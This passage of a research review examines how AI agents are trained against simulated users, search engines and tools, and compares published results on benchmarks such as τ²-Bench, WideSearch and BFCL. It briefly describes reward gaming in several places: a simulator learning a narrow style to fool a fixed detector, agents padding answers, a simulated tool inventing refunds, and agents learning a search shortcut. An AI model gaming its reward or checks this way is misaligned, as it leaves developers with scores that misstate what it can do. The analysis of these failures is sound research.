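Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instruction, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulator conveys. The simulator receives only a summary of the task, while the judge has the full list of details, so paraphrasing the summary adds little to the coverage score. Termination rewards the simulator for ending the conversation once it has conveyed everything, and penalises it for leaving early.

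Gul and colleagues reward the simulator for naturalness using a detector, a small model trained to tell real users from simulated ones. They retrain the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations because, with a fixed detector, the simulator learned within 75 steps to write in a narrow style, with long messages and few turns, that always passed as real. Using a general chat model to judge naturalness also worked badly. Simulators trained that way passed as natural in 14.0% or 24.5% of conversations, depending on the prompt, compared with 42.0% for one trained with no naturalness reward.

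In the study, a conversation counts as valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the details and evades at least one of three detectors.

| Who plays the user | Details covered | Natural conversations | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
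| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

### What the repairs leave out

Reinforcement learning improved UserLM-2.0 mostly by keeping it on task. It counts as natural under a lenient rule that requires it to fool only one detector out of three. Reinforcement learning also made it easier to recognise for a detector trained specifically on its own conversations. Gul and colleagues found that such a detector gave these conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real, compared with 25.3% for the version before reinforcement learning and 96.4% for real conversations.

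UserLM-2.0 still struggles with complicated tasks. When it had seven details to convey, 13% of its conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones. It also used a median of 59 words per detail, while people used 34. It was trained on conversations with chatbots that had no tools, so its training data had no examples of users waiting for a booking system to respond or checking whether the agent had really changed an order.

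The human participants in the τ-bench studies were also playing a role, negotiating over products that weren't their own, such as a thermostat. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a genuine need. People whose own money is at stake may argue for longer, lie about what happened or dispute the charge with their bank, and neither study could measure how often they do.

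## Training with simulated tools and testing on real ones

An agent got slightly worse at using real tools after training against the simulator that scored as most accurate on the Qwen team's benchmark, but agents trained against cruder simulators have improved a lot. The difference depends on what the agents still had to learn and how much outside information their developers supplied.

### A language model in place of Google

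In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer factual questions using search results written by a language model instead of a real search engine. One training run makes about 64,000 searches, which they estimate would cost $586.70 through a paid interface to Google, compared with $70.80 to rent processors for their largest simulator.

For each question, the agent reasons in writing, sends a query, receives five documents of about 30 words each, and then either searches again or answers. The reward compares its answer with the correct one:

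reward = 2 × shared words/(words in the agent's answer + words in the correct answer).

Under an earlier reward, agents padded their answers to raise the chance of including the right one. With this formula, extra words lower the reward unless they are correct.

The simulator's prompt tells the model that it is the Google search engine and asks for documents that are either "useful" or "noisy", meaning that they do or don't help with the question. A random draw decides which kind it asks for. At step *i* of *m*, the probability of noisy documents is

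*p*ᵢ = *p*₀ + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)(4^(*i*/*m*) − 1)/3,

where *p*₀ is the probability at the start and *p*₁ the probability at the end. For an agent based on Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, it rose from 0 to 25% and was still only about 8% halfway through. The agent could therefore learn the basic procedure from good results before it had to cope with bad ones.

During testing, agents that searched used real Google. The table gives the 3B base model's average accuracy across seven sets of questions.

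| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 8.82% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 18.54% |
| Prompted simulator, 3B | 29.44% |
| Prompted simulator, 7B | 31.39% |
| Prompted simulator, 14B | 31.50% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 3B | 30.47% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7B | 33.53% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14B | 34.47% |
| Real Google | 32.81% |

The prompted 3B simulator was no larger than the agent and had no extra training on search results, but training with it produced 86% of the improvement that training with Google did. Fine-tuning the simulators added one to three points.

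Training with the fine-tuned 14B simulator produced a score 1.7 points higher than training with Google, but this is weak evidence that a simulated search engine works better for training than a real one. On six of the seven tests, the scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests about 500 questions each. With so few questions, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

The two kinds of training also differ in their noise schedules, since Google's results don't get steadily worse. When Sun and colleagues instead kept the probability of noisy documents at 50% throughout, the agent scored 32.59%, about the same as with Google. The simulator's small lead therefore depended on how the developers set the noise. We can't tell whether the total amount of noise or its timing mattered, because the change affected both.

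### The answer in the simulator's prompt

Unlike Google, the simulators were given the question the agent was working on and its correct answer in their prompt. Sun and colleagues included these to make up for gaps in the simulator's knowledge. They describe only one prompt, so the simulators without fine-tuning presumably had the answers too.

The question in one of their examples is who came second in the 2018 Tour de France. A simulated document correctly puts Tom Dumoulin second. The prompt had supplied that fact, which the reward depended on. But the model wrongly put Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third.

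The fine-tuned simulators had also learned from real search results. Sun and colleagues first had a language model answer questions with a real search engine and recorded its queries and the documents it received. A model then labelled each document as useful if it contained enough information to answer the query and noisy if it didn't, and the simulators learned to write both kinds.

The outside information in this experiment was therefore the correct answers, which went into both the prompt and the reward, and the recorded search results used to fine-tune some of the simulators. Agents trained with Google were also rewarded using the correct answers, but they had to find those answers in Google's results.

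### What the search agent learned

Most of what the agent learned seems to be how to use search engines in general. The base model's starting score was probably low partly because it had trouble with the required format, since base models aren't trained to follow instructions. The instruction-following version of the same model scored 25.09% when Sun and colleagues gave it search results, without reinforcement learning. Training without search roughly doubled the base model's score, and that gain must have come from better use of what the model already knew. The agent trained this way answers from memory, so part of the gap between it and the other agents comes from their use of Google during the test.

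Agents also learned when to search and what to do with the results. When Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-3B, the number of searches first fell sharply as the agent stopped making redundant ones, then rose along with the reward. In one example, an agent was asked where Clara Novello's father was born. Its first results gave his name, Vincent Novello, but not his birthplace, so it searched for him and found that he was born in London.

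None of this depends much on how Google behaves. For instance, the simulator could hardly teach an agent which wordings bring up the best pages on Google, because a random draw determined whether the documents would be useful. The simulator also had the answer in its prompt, so it could write a useful document even for a badly worded query. The one to three points from fine-tuning may reflect something about Google, probably the style of its results, as Sun and colleagues suggest. If so, that information came from the recordings rather than the simulator's pretraining.

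False statements in the simulated documents also had little chance to do harm. Sun and colleagues trained the agent only on the words it wrote itself, so it didn't learn to reproduce the documents. They rewarded it for correct answers, and in the test it got its facts from Google. A simulated booking system would be riskier, because an agent may act on a wrong refund rule without looking anything up.

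### Simulators that learn from recorded sessions

DreamGym, Chen and colleagues' system for training agents against a language model, uses much more outside information. They tested it on the online shop WebShop, the household game ALFWorld and WebArena, a set of working websites that includes a shop, a forum and a site for software projects. All three are research systems, so the "real" environment is a program that executes the agent's actions, and no real purchases take place.

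The simulator, called an experience model, is a language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on recorded sessions. For each recorded step, a stronger model had added an explanation of why the action led to that result. During training, the simulator receives the task, the history, the agent's latest action and the most similar earlier steps from a store called the replay buffer. It reasons about what the action would do and writes the next page as a short list of its elements. At the end of the session, it gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

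The replay buffer starts with steps from the real environment, and DreamGym adds simulated ones as the agent practises. The real steps give the simulator facts to copy, but as the buffer grows, the simulator could also copy its own earlier mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, removing the buffer lowered scores by 4.7 points in the shop and 3.6 on WebArena. Removing the simulator's written reasoning lowered them more, by 8.1 and 6.0 points.

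The same model also writes new tasks for the agent. It starts from tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, and produces harder variations of them. A task's value as a starting point is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of attempts that succeed. This value is highest when half succeed and zero when all or none do. In GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical rewards, so choosing tasks this way avoids wasted practice. Without the task generator, the agent's success rate in the shop fell by 6.6 points.

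Chen and colleagues' theorem about when a simulated gain carries over to reality also subtracts a penalty for how far each update moves the policy. If δ is the largest change in any possible situation, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ), and rewards are at most 1, the penalty is

4γδ/(1 − γ)³.

At an effective horizon of 10 steps, δ would have to stay below about 0.0003 to keep this penalty under 1 out of a possible 10. GRPO and PPO, a related method that Chen and colleagues also used, discourage large changes but don't enforce a limit in every situation.

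The table shows average success rates in the real environments. The reinforcement learning rows average over three agents and both methods, and the imitation row averages over the three agents.

| Training | Shop | Household tasks | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 20,000 real steps | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Real training, 80,000 steps | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Simulated training | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
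| Simulated training, then 5,000 real steps | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

In the shop and the household game, agents trained in simulation did slightly worse on average than agents trained in the real environments. After another 5,000 steps of real training, their averages in both were higher than those of agents that had trained only in the real environments, for sixteen times as many steps. Simulated training seems to be able to replace a good deal of real training, but how much is uncertain because the comparison doesn't include agents trained for 5,000 real steps without simulated training.

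Chen and colleagues list the simulated training as using no real data, but that label covers only the agent's own practice. The simulator had learned from 3,600 recorded sessions in the shop, 5,200 in the household game and 4,800 on WebArena. At their estimate of roughly ten steps per session, that is about 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment. Many of these sessions came from human demonstrators, expert programs or the best agents on WebArena's public leaderboard, so they included successes that an untrained agent might have taken a long time to achieve.

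In the shop, practice in simulation made better use of such recordings than imitation did, nearly doubling the success rate, but in the household game imitation did better. Whether practice beats imitation therefore depends on the environment, even when the simulator has plenty of real data.

Simulated training had its clearest lead on WebArena, where the real training barely worked. Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at a time and had to reset the websites by hand. Some sessions failed to execute and the benchmark scored some tasks wrongly, but the training used all of them. On a test of 165 tasks, the averages correspond to about 19 successes after simulated training and 11 after real training. One passage in the paper gives success rates above 30% after simulated training, but the reported results range from 9.1% to 14.5%, so the 30% may be a relative improvement. A simulator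 that never crashes helps developers, but this result doesn't show that it taught the agents more about websites than well-run real training would have.

### How much the simulated practice adds

Recorded examples can also improve an agent directly. Simia, the system in which Li and colleagues had o4-mini play an airline and a retail desk, allows a comparison of the stages of training. They tested the agents on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, with a language model playing the customer.

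| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Imitation of about 5,000 seed trajectories | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Imitation of 90,000 simulated trajectories | 40.1% | 49.3% |
| The same, then simulated reinforcement learning | 42.8% | 51.0% |

Reinforcement learning, the only stage where the agent tries its own actions and receives simulated responses, added 2.7 and 1.7 points. Imitating the seed trajectories alone raised the scores by 15.7 and 11.9 points. Those trajectories came from working tools and match the two desks in the test.

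Training on the 90,000 simulated trajectories raised the agents' scores by another 9.7 and 13.6 points beyond training on the seeds. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote these trajectories, using a seed trajectory as an example each time. The two models score 67.6% and 63.2% on the same test, so the agents were imitating much stronger models. Even when Li and colleagues used equal numbers of simulated and seed trajectories, the simulated ones worked better on τ²-Bench. A likely reason is that the simulated trajectories contained better decisions, which would help the trained agents even if they learned nothing from the simulated tools' responses.

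Reinforcement learning with the simulator helped more on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks that involve several programs. After imitation learning, Qwen2.5-7B completed 57.8% of the tasks with two programs and 27.3% of those with three. Reinforcement learning in the real environment raised these figures to 60.8% and 28.6%, while the simulator raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%. Judging by the percentages, each set probably has only about 50 tasks, so the simulator's lead over the real environment amounts to two or three tasks.

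Li and colleagues attribute this lead to more informative errors. The real environment returned short, fixed failure messages, while the simulator's messages gave specific reasons, such as a meeting overlapping with a lunch break. If they are right, the simulator was better for training because it was less faithful to the real environment, adding information about calendars that the agent could also use with the real program.

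How far such training reaches beyond the simulated desks is less certain. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, later compared an 8B model trained with Li and colleagues' method against untrained Qwen3-8B. Its success rose from 28.0% to 51.0% on the airline desk and from 41.2% to 49.3% on the retail desk. It fell from 20.8% to 15.1% on τ²-Bench's telecom desk, which the seed trajectories didn't cover. (The untrained model's 28.0% compares with 16.0% in Li and colleagues' own airline test, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.)

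On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a broad test of tool calls, the same model's score fell from 44.0% to 19.8% overall and from 42.1% to 1.5% in conversations with several turns. A mismatch in format could explain part of the drop. The model had the best score in the comparison, 86.5%, for not calling irrelevant tools, and a model can score well on that measure if the test can't read its calls. The decline at the telecom desk is smaller but harder to explain by format. It suggests that much of what the model had learned was specific to the airline and retail desks.

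### Tools that never existed

An agent can't learn the peculiarities of real tools from invented ones, so training it on invented tools and trying it on real ones can test how much of its improvement comes from general skills. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the large model Qwen3-235B invent 15,096 tasks, with about four tools for each. The model started from short descriptions of people and their work, such as an engineer with a faulty database.

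The model first wrote a full plan for each task and then moved important details into a private note for the simulated user. In one task, the agent is told only that an online checkout is failing again. The simulated user knows that a new version has just gone live and that the system has run out of memory, but reveals this only if the agent asks.

A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, simulated both the user and the tools. For each task, its prompt included the earlier tool calls and responses, about 30 on average, so that it could answer an identical call the same way on every attempt. Without this, two attempts with the same actions might have earned different rewards. The same model also scored the attempts. It gave credit for the intermediate goals the agent reached and the questions it asked, but no reward if the agent did something the task prohibited, such as rebooting the system.

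The outside information was different in kind from the tested tools. Lyu and colleagues added about 4,000 mathematics and search problems from an existing collection, which the agent worked on with a real Python interpreter. They had Qwen3-235B rewrite the problems and solve each one three times, and kept only those where all three answers agreed. The table shows the separate contributions of these problems and the invented tools, again for an agent based on Qwen3-8B.

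| Training | τ²-Bench, average of three desks | BFCL, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 28.1% |
| Mathematics and search problems only | 28.8% | 37.9% |
| With invented tools, no details hidden | 28.7% | 39.1% |
| With invented tools, details hidden | 43.3% | 42.6% |

Practice with invented tools made almost no difference when the agent had all the details from the start. When it had to ask for them, its success rate on τ²-Bench was about 14.5 points higher than after training on mathematics and search problems alone. The agent seems to have learned mainly to find out what it was missing before it acted. This is useful in airline customer service even if the agent has never practised it, and τ²-Bench gives the agent the airline's rules.

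The tool simulator didn't need to be a large model either. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the small model with Qwen3-235B, the agents did no better. This makes sense if the agents are learning when to ask a question, because a larger model's extra knowledge of real software would help little in simulating tools that don't exist.

Some of the skill may have come from Qwen3-235B, which wrote the tasks and demonstrated how to solve them. But a larger agent, with 14 billion weights, scored 44.7% on the telecom desk, compared with 37.7% for Qwen3-235B. The agent scored lower than Qwen3-235B on the airline and retail desks. Trial and error in an invented environment can make an agent better than the model that designed the environment, at least in one area.

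### Agents that write their own environment

The circularity objection applies most directly when the same model is both agent and simulator, because no other model supplies knowledge during practice. Whatever the agent gains must come from its own weights or from outside information.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, had agents write both their search queries and the results in one continuous text. They first measured how much of the models' knowledge went unused. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Llama-3.1-8B was right about 35% of the time with a single attempt. With 1,024 attempts per question, it produced at least one right answer for 87.2% of the questions.

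Some of those successes must be lucky guesses, but the gap suggests that the model had learned far more than its first answers showed. The difficulty was picking the right answer. A majority vote among the attempts didn't do this reliably, and longer reasoning didn't help when the total amount of text was held equal. The agent couldn't work out the facts by reasoning, as it might work out a consequence of known rules.

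A reward can select for successful attempts during training by making them more likely. Fan and colleagues rewarded the right format and used other rewards calculated by fixed rules. In question answering, such rules normally compare the final answer with a correct one, so the answer key would be the main outside information here. Fan and colleagues report that the resulting agents beat ones trained with ZeroSearch or a real search engine. They also report that the agents could switch to real search without further training, and call this preliminary evidence of transfer.

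The EnvACE method applies the same idea to software tools. The model writes a tool call, writes the tool's response itself, and then uses that response to choose its next action. Training rewards both kinds of text according to whether the whole session succeeded, and compares each reward with the average for that kind of text.

This arrangement risks simulator exploitation because the simulated tool is rewarded when the agent succeeds. Suppose the agent cancels a partly flown ticket and the simulated tool reports that the airline has refunded it. If the session counts as a success, training makes both the cancellation and the imaginary refund more likely. Only the scoring can prevent this, and Xu and colleagues scored some tasks with automatic checks and others with a language model that worked through a checklist. Those checks and the existing collection of tasks they trained on are where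 outside information could enter.

Even so, the agents improved when tested on real tools. Training one model as both the agent and the tools raised Qwen3-8B's score on τ²-Bench from 30.0% to 36.7%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. When Xu and colleagues trained separate models for the two roles, the agent scored 35.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on combining the roles in one model.

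The 8B agent improved by 16 points on airline tasks and about 8 on retail tasks, but fell from 20.8% to 17.3% on telecom tasks. A 4B agent gained less than a point on τ²-Bench and fell from 37.3% to 29.6% on BFCL's longer conversations. Training on self-written responses can evidently bring out useful knowledge, but it can also damage skills the model already had.

Xu and colleagues also tried using the trained model to rehearse a task before doing it for real. An agent that rehearsed twice and then read a summary of the rehearsals scored 38.0% on τ²-Bench, compared with 31.4% without rehearsal and 32.2% when the untrained model was used to rehearse. These figures come from a single run, and the trained model's rehearsals may have helped because they contained better actions, not more accurate responses. Xu and colleagues caution that a rehearsed response is "not a verified fact about the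 world", and recommend real execution and verification wherever mistakes would be serious, as in finance.

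## What changes when the simulator is given more facts, or invented ones

If simulated training works by passing on facts about the real world, agents should improve more when the simulator has more of those facts, and little or not at all when the facts are invented. In experiments from 2026, more facts usually helped, but agents also got better at searching real text after training in worlds where every fact was made up. They must have learned something other than real-world facts in those worlds.

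### Simulated office work

The Qwen team trained agents with its own simulator. One experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* concerns OpenClaw, an open-source platform where agents handle chores such as scheduling, sorting email and managing files. The simulator had learned from recordings that included no OpenClaw sessions.

The team took a small pool of real OpenClaw sessions and extracted the user's request and the computer's initial state, such as installed applications and folder contents, from each one. It varied both to produce 4,000 tasks, each with a checklist for scoring the result. The team then trained an agent with 35 billion weights on these tasks, in sessions of up to 50 turns. Either the team's larger simulator or an ordinary Qwen model, Qwen3.6-Plus, generated the computer's responses. The table shows the agent's scores on two tests of this kind of work.

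| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The agent gained almost nothing from practising against the ordinary model. The Qwen team concludes that training a simulator specifically for the role is critical, but the two simulators also started from different models. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld simulator began as Qwen3.5-397B, which scored about four points higher on AgentWorldBench than Qwen3.6-Plus even before it learned from the recordings. Training an agent against the original Qwen3.5-397B would show how much the recordings added.

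The simulator can't have learned anything specific to OpenClaw from the recordings either. Its information about those computers came from the few real sessions behind the tasks and from its general knowledge of software. Its advantage was probably in working out believable responses from a given starting state.

### Instructions taken from real runs

For software tools, the Qwen team varied what the simulator was told. Two strong agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first solved tasks with real tools, and the team kept only the sessions that passed an automatic check. It turned these into prompts for the simulator, each with three parts. The first describes the tools and the server's configuration. The second summarises what the agent can't see, such as database contents, permissions and available services. The third gives instructions for each turn, including which errors to produce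 and which results to hold back, and specifies the final state the task requires.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulation without control instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulation with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

Both tests run the agent's calls on real software and check the outcome with a program. Of MCPMark's 127 tasks, the agent completed about four more after training in simulation without the instructions, and about sixteen more after training with them. With the instructions, the success rate on file-system tasks rose from 16.7% to 30.0%, but on GitHub tasks it stayed at 17.4%. No version of the agent completed any of the browser tasks in the Playwright category.

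The instructions may have helped by giving the simulator facts or by adding difficulties, and the experiment can't separate the two. The Qwen team writes that without the instructions the simulator lacked the grounding to respond faithfully, but it also credits the planned difficulties, such as a batch operation that fails halfway. In a calendar task, the instructions could supply the facts that there are fourteen meetings and two are locked, then add a difficulty by having the simulator return only seven of them on the first call. Testing a simulator given only the facts would show whether the difficulties matter.

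The team argues that the agent's gain didn't come from exploiting the simulator's quirks or from correct answers leaking through the instructions, because the agent was tested on real software with tasks unrelated to the training tasks. The test does rule out the first explanation, since a trick that works only in simulation can't organise files on a real disk. The agent also can't have memorised the test's answers.

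But the test doesn't show that the simulator's own knowledge produced the improvement. Suppose the real calendar tool returns at most 50 entries per call, and Claude requested the next page to get the rest. Following instructions based on that session, the simulator would split its results in the same way. An agent trained in this simulation would learn to request the next page, and would do better with the real calendar. The agent would have learned this in simulation, but the information would have come from Claude's session with the real calendar.

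### Predicting what the environment will return

An agent can also learn from real responses without a separate simulator. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes RWML, a method in which the agent learns to predict how the environment will respond to its actions.

The agent first attempts each training task three or six times in the environment, and RWML ignores whether it succeeds. Each step then becomes an exercise. Given the history and an action, the agent reasons about what will happen and writes the response it expects, *ô*. An embedding model, *E*, turns the expected response and the real one, *o*, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is

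1 if 1 − cos(*E*(*ô*), *E*(*o*)) < τ, and 0 otherwise,

where the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and τ is a fixed threshold. The prediction can therefore use different words from the real response. Most of the exercises that a lightly trained model already gets right are left out, so that the agent spends its effort on responses that are harder to predict.

RWML's developers tested it on ALFWorld, the household game, with a 7B agent, and on τ²-Bench, the customer-service test, with an 8B agent.

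| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Predicting responses (RWML) | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| RWML, then reward for completing tasks | 87.9% | 43.7% |

The format-only agent had the same data and the same amount of training, so neither better formatting nor exposure to the sessions can explain much of the gain from prediction. On τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. In one example, the trained agent considered that a customer's phone might be in airplane mode, which the untrained agent overlooked.

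Whether real responses helped depended on how the agents were trained on them. When the developers trained the same agents to reproduce the responses word for word, without reasoning first, success fell to 2.8% on ALFWorld and 27.9% on τ²-Bench. The agents had the same facts available, but learning them this way damaged their ability to act.

Some of the responses in this experiment were not real, though, because a language model plays the customer in τ²-Bench. The main results use the same customer model in training and in testing. When the agent learned to predict a customer's reply, it was learning how that model responds.

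The Qwen team got a similar result with its own 35B agent. It rewarded the agent for predicting recorded responses one turn at a time, with no tool calls, and tested it on ordinary tasks. The agent's score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 62.3 to 71.3 on a newer version of BFCL, the test of tool calls.

One of the team's examples shows how prediction can help. The task was to set up a mailing list with the mail server Postfix, which kept rejecting the list's address as an unknown recipient. Before the training, the model predicted that Postfix would choose a delivery route first and check the recipient later, so it kept changing the route until time ran out. After the training, the model correctly predicted that Postfix checks the recipient first, so it added the address to the list of known recipients, and the messages went through.

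It's hard to say whether the recordings taught the model this fact about Postfix or taught it to use something it had already read. Postfix is well documented, so the second explanation is plausible. In turns where the model explicitly predicted the next response, its accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

### Searching for facts that don't exist

Simulating a real search engine risks planting false facts, and the agent may already know the answer and skip the search. The Qwen team avoided both problems by inventing the whole world. One scenario is set in 2030, when 430 people have moved to Mars, and the simulator writes news articles and population records that fit.

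The team built about 1,000 such worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows. It designed the database tables from real documents on a subject, and a language model filled the tables with invented records. A program then queried the database for an answer, and a language model wrote a question to match. One world contains a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands but invented phones. Automatic checks confirmed that prices and trends were realistic and that searching the real web wouldn't turn up the answers.

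During training, the simulator acted as the search engine for these worlds. The team then tested the agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require collecting information from the real web into a table. Item F1 scores the table's cells with the formula ZeroSearch used as its reward, and row F1 measures how completely the agent filled in each row.

| Agent | Training | Item F1 | Row F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
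| 35B | None | 34.02 | 13.72 |
| 35B | Fictional worlds | 50.31 | 24.21 |
| 397B | None | 70.11 | 45.69 |
| 397B | Fictional worlds | 73.98 | 51.74 |

The smaller agent gained 16 points on real searches, even though it saw no true search results in this training. This contradicts the simple prediction that invented facts should hurt performance. The larger agent gained less, but it also had less left to learn.

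Although the individual facts in these worlds were false, much about how they arranged information was true to the web, so *Qwen-AgentWorld* overstates the separation when it claims they have no connection to any real search engine or database. The tables followed patterns from real documents, and checks kept the invented data close to real price ranges and trends. The simulator was also trained to predict results from about 20,000 recorded search sessions.

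Training the same 35B agent to predict recorded responses raised its item F1 on WideSearch from 33.38 to 46.17. That gain of about 13 points, from real results, was close to the 16 points it gained from training with invented ones. The agent probably lacked some general skill that either kind of training could supply, such as anticipating what a query will return and deciding what to look up next.

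### Why one agent opened more pages

The Qwen team also trained the 35B agent with a live search engine and compared the two versions over the first 60 training steps. Item F1 reached 50.3 for the agent trained in simulation and 45.6 for the one trained on live search.

Both agents learned to search more efficiently, cutting their searches from about 5 to 3.5 per session. But they differed in how often they used a second tool, which extracts the full text of a page.

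| Page extractions per session | At the start | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in fictional worlds | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Trained with live search | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The difference comes from the simulator's instructions. They required it to write snippets, the short summaries in search results, that "tease information without fully answering", and to mix relevant results with background material. An agent that relied on these snippets would usually miss part of the answer, so the agent trained in the simulator learned to open pages. Real snippets often contained enough information, so the agent trained with real search learned to skip that step.

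Opening pages probably helps on WideSearch, because an agent has to fill a whole table and a snippet rarely covers every column. On questions that a snippet answers, opening pages would waste time and money. The simulated environment was therefore better preparation for this test, but not necessarily a better search engine to learn from in general.

The training tasks must have differed too, because a live search engine can't find the leading smartphones of 2029. If the agent trained on live search could answer its questions from snippets alone, the difference in tasks may have caused part of the 4.7-point gap. The comparison also comes from the simulator's developer, covers only 60 steps and appears to rest on one run of each kind.

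It doesn't include a simulated search engine with ordinary snippets either, because the team used the restrictive instructions from the start. The benefit may therefore have come from withholding information, which doesn't require a language model. A developer could test this by cutting every real snippet to half its length, which takes a line or two of code, and training an agent on the live results. If that agent also learned to open pages and matched the one trained with the simulator, the simulator's knowledge would explain little of the benefit.

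### A world made by rules

The Qwen team used language models to invent the records in its worlds and write the search results. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) built its environment without language models.

A program generates 1,000 people in 100 family trees, gives them friends, jobs and hobbies, and writes an article about each person from a template. It also generates questions with up to seven links, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" Each question comes with a matching query in Prolog, a logic programming language, and running the query gives all the correct answers. New worlds take almost no effort to make, and the answer key can't be wrong about the fictional world.

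The agent receives only the question. It writes search queries, and an ordinary retrieval program finds the three closest articles for each. Kabra and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 7 billion weights on about 55,000 questions, each of which appeared only once. The reward was based on the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones.

They then tested the agents on six sets of questions, five about the real world and one about invented people and places. These tests used fixed collections of documents, mostly Wikipedia passages, rather than live search. All four models improved on all six sets. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, rose from 16.8 to 55.8 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from two documents. Its starting score was so low that part of this gain may have come from learning to format its searches correctly.

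For comparison, Kabra and colleagues trained the same models on 55,000 real questions with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B, from one training run of each kind.

| Test | Untrained | Trained in the fictional world | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
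| SynthWorlds, real names | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

Real training did better on the first three tests, which draw on the same period of Wikipedia as the real training questions. Kabra and colleagues report that fictional training did better for the Qwen models on the three newer tests. That is true on average, but much of the lead comes from the SynthWorlds test with invented names, which resembles the fictional training. Real training was slightly better on the version with real names. For the Llama and Phi models, real training also did better on average across the newer tests.

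The strongest evidence for training in the fictional world comes from FRAMES, because its questions are about real subjects and the agent trained on fiction still scored 4 points higher. But practice with longer chains of steps may explain that lead better than the absence of real facts does. FRAMES questions can require up to 15 steps. The fictional training included chains of seven, while HotpotQA, one of the two sources of the real training questions, needs only two documents per question.

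### Procedures and facts

The two versions of SynthWorlds help show what the agents learned. They contain the same questions about the same network of relationships, but one uses real names and the other invented ones. An agent that only searches should do equally well on both, while one that also relies on its memory should do better with the real names.

Untrained Qwen2.5-3B scored about 8 points higher with the real names. Training on Wikipedia widened this gap to 11 points, while training in the fictional world closed it. The agent has to search in a world of invented people because it never gets a reward there for recalling facts from pretraining, whereas with real questions it can get the same reward for recalling a fact as for looking it up.

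The agents' knowledge barely changed. On PopQA, a test of factual recall without search, Qwen2.5-7B was right 16.5% of the time before training, 16.7% after the fictional training and 16.4% after the real training. (Phi-4-mini was an exception, falling from 17.6% to 15.5% after the fictional training.) The wider gap after training on Wikipedia therefore probably reflects a greater tendency to use what the model already remembered.

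The agents mostly learned a procedure, which was to split the question into parts, search for the first link, and use the result to write the next query. This works in any collection of documents. The trained agents did as well in a newly generated world of 1,000 people as in the one they had practised in, and slightly worse in a world ten times larger. The Qwen models also learned to adjust their number of searches roughly in proportion to the number of links in the question. Llama's number of searches levelled off on longer questions, and Phi's didn't adapt.

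Agents can learn a bad procedure even from an environment whose facts are correct. In a variant of the training, Kabra and colleagues added conditions to half of the questions, such as a particular date of birth or an unusual job. These details were so distinctive that pasting the whole question into the search often brought up the right article at once. The agents learned to paste in whole questions, and they kept doing so with real questions.

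One test question was which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". An agent trained only on chains of relationships searched for the performer, found Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him and correctly answered "Hey Jude". The agent trained with added conditions searched for the entire question, then a series of near-copies, and gave the title of one of Lennon's own songs. The fictional world's rules were exact, and no language model had made an error that the agent could exploit, but training in that world rewarded a shortcut that rarely works elsewhere.

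A third variant added comparisons, such as which of two people is older. This improved the agents' answers to real comparison questions but not their overall performance. Adding more kinds of questions helped only where the new questions called for the same procedure as the test questions.

As with ZeroSearch, invented facts do little harm here because the agent looks up the real facts during the test. Neither set of search experiments includes an agent that has to act on a rule it can't look up.

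### Running the tools instead of simulating them

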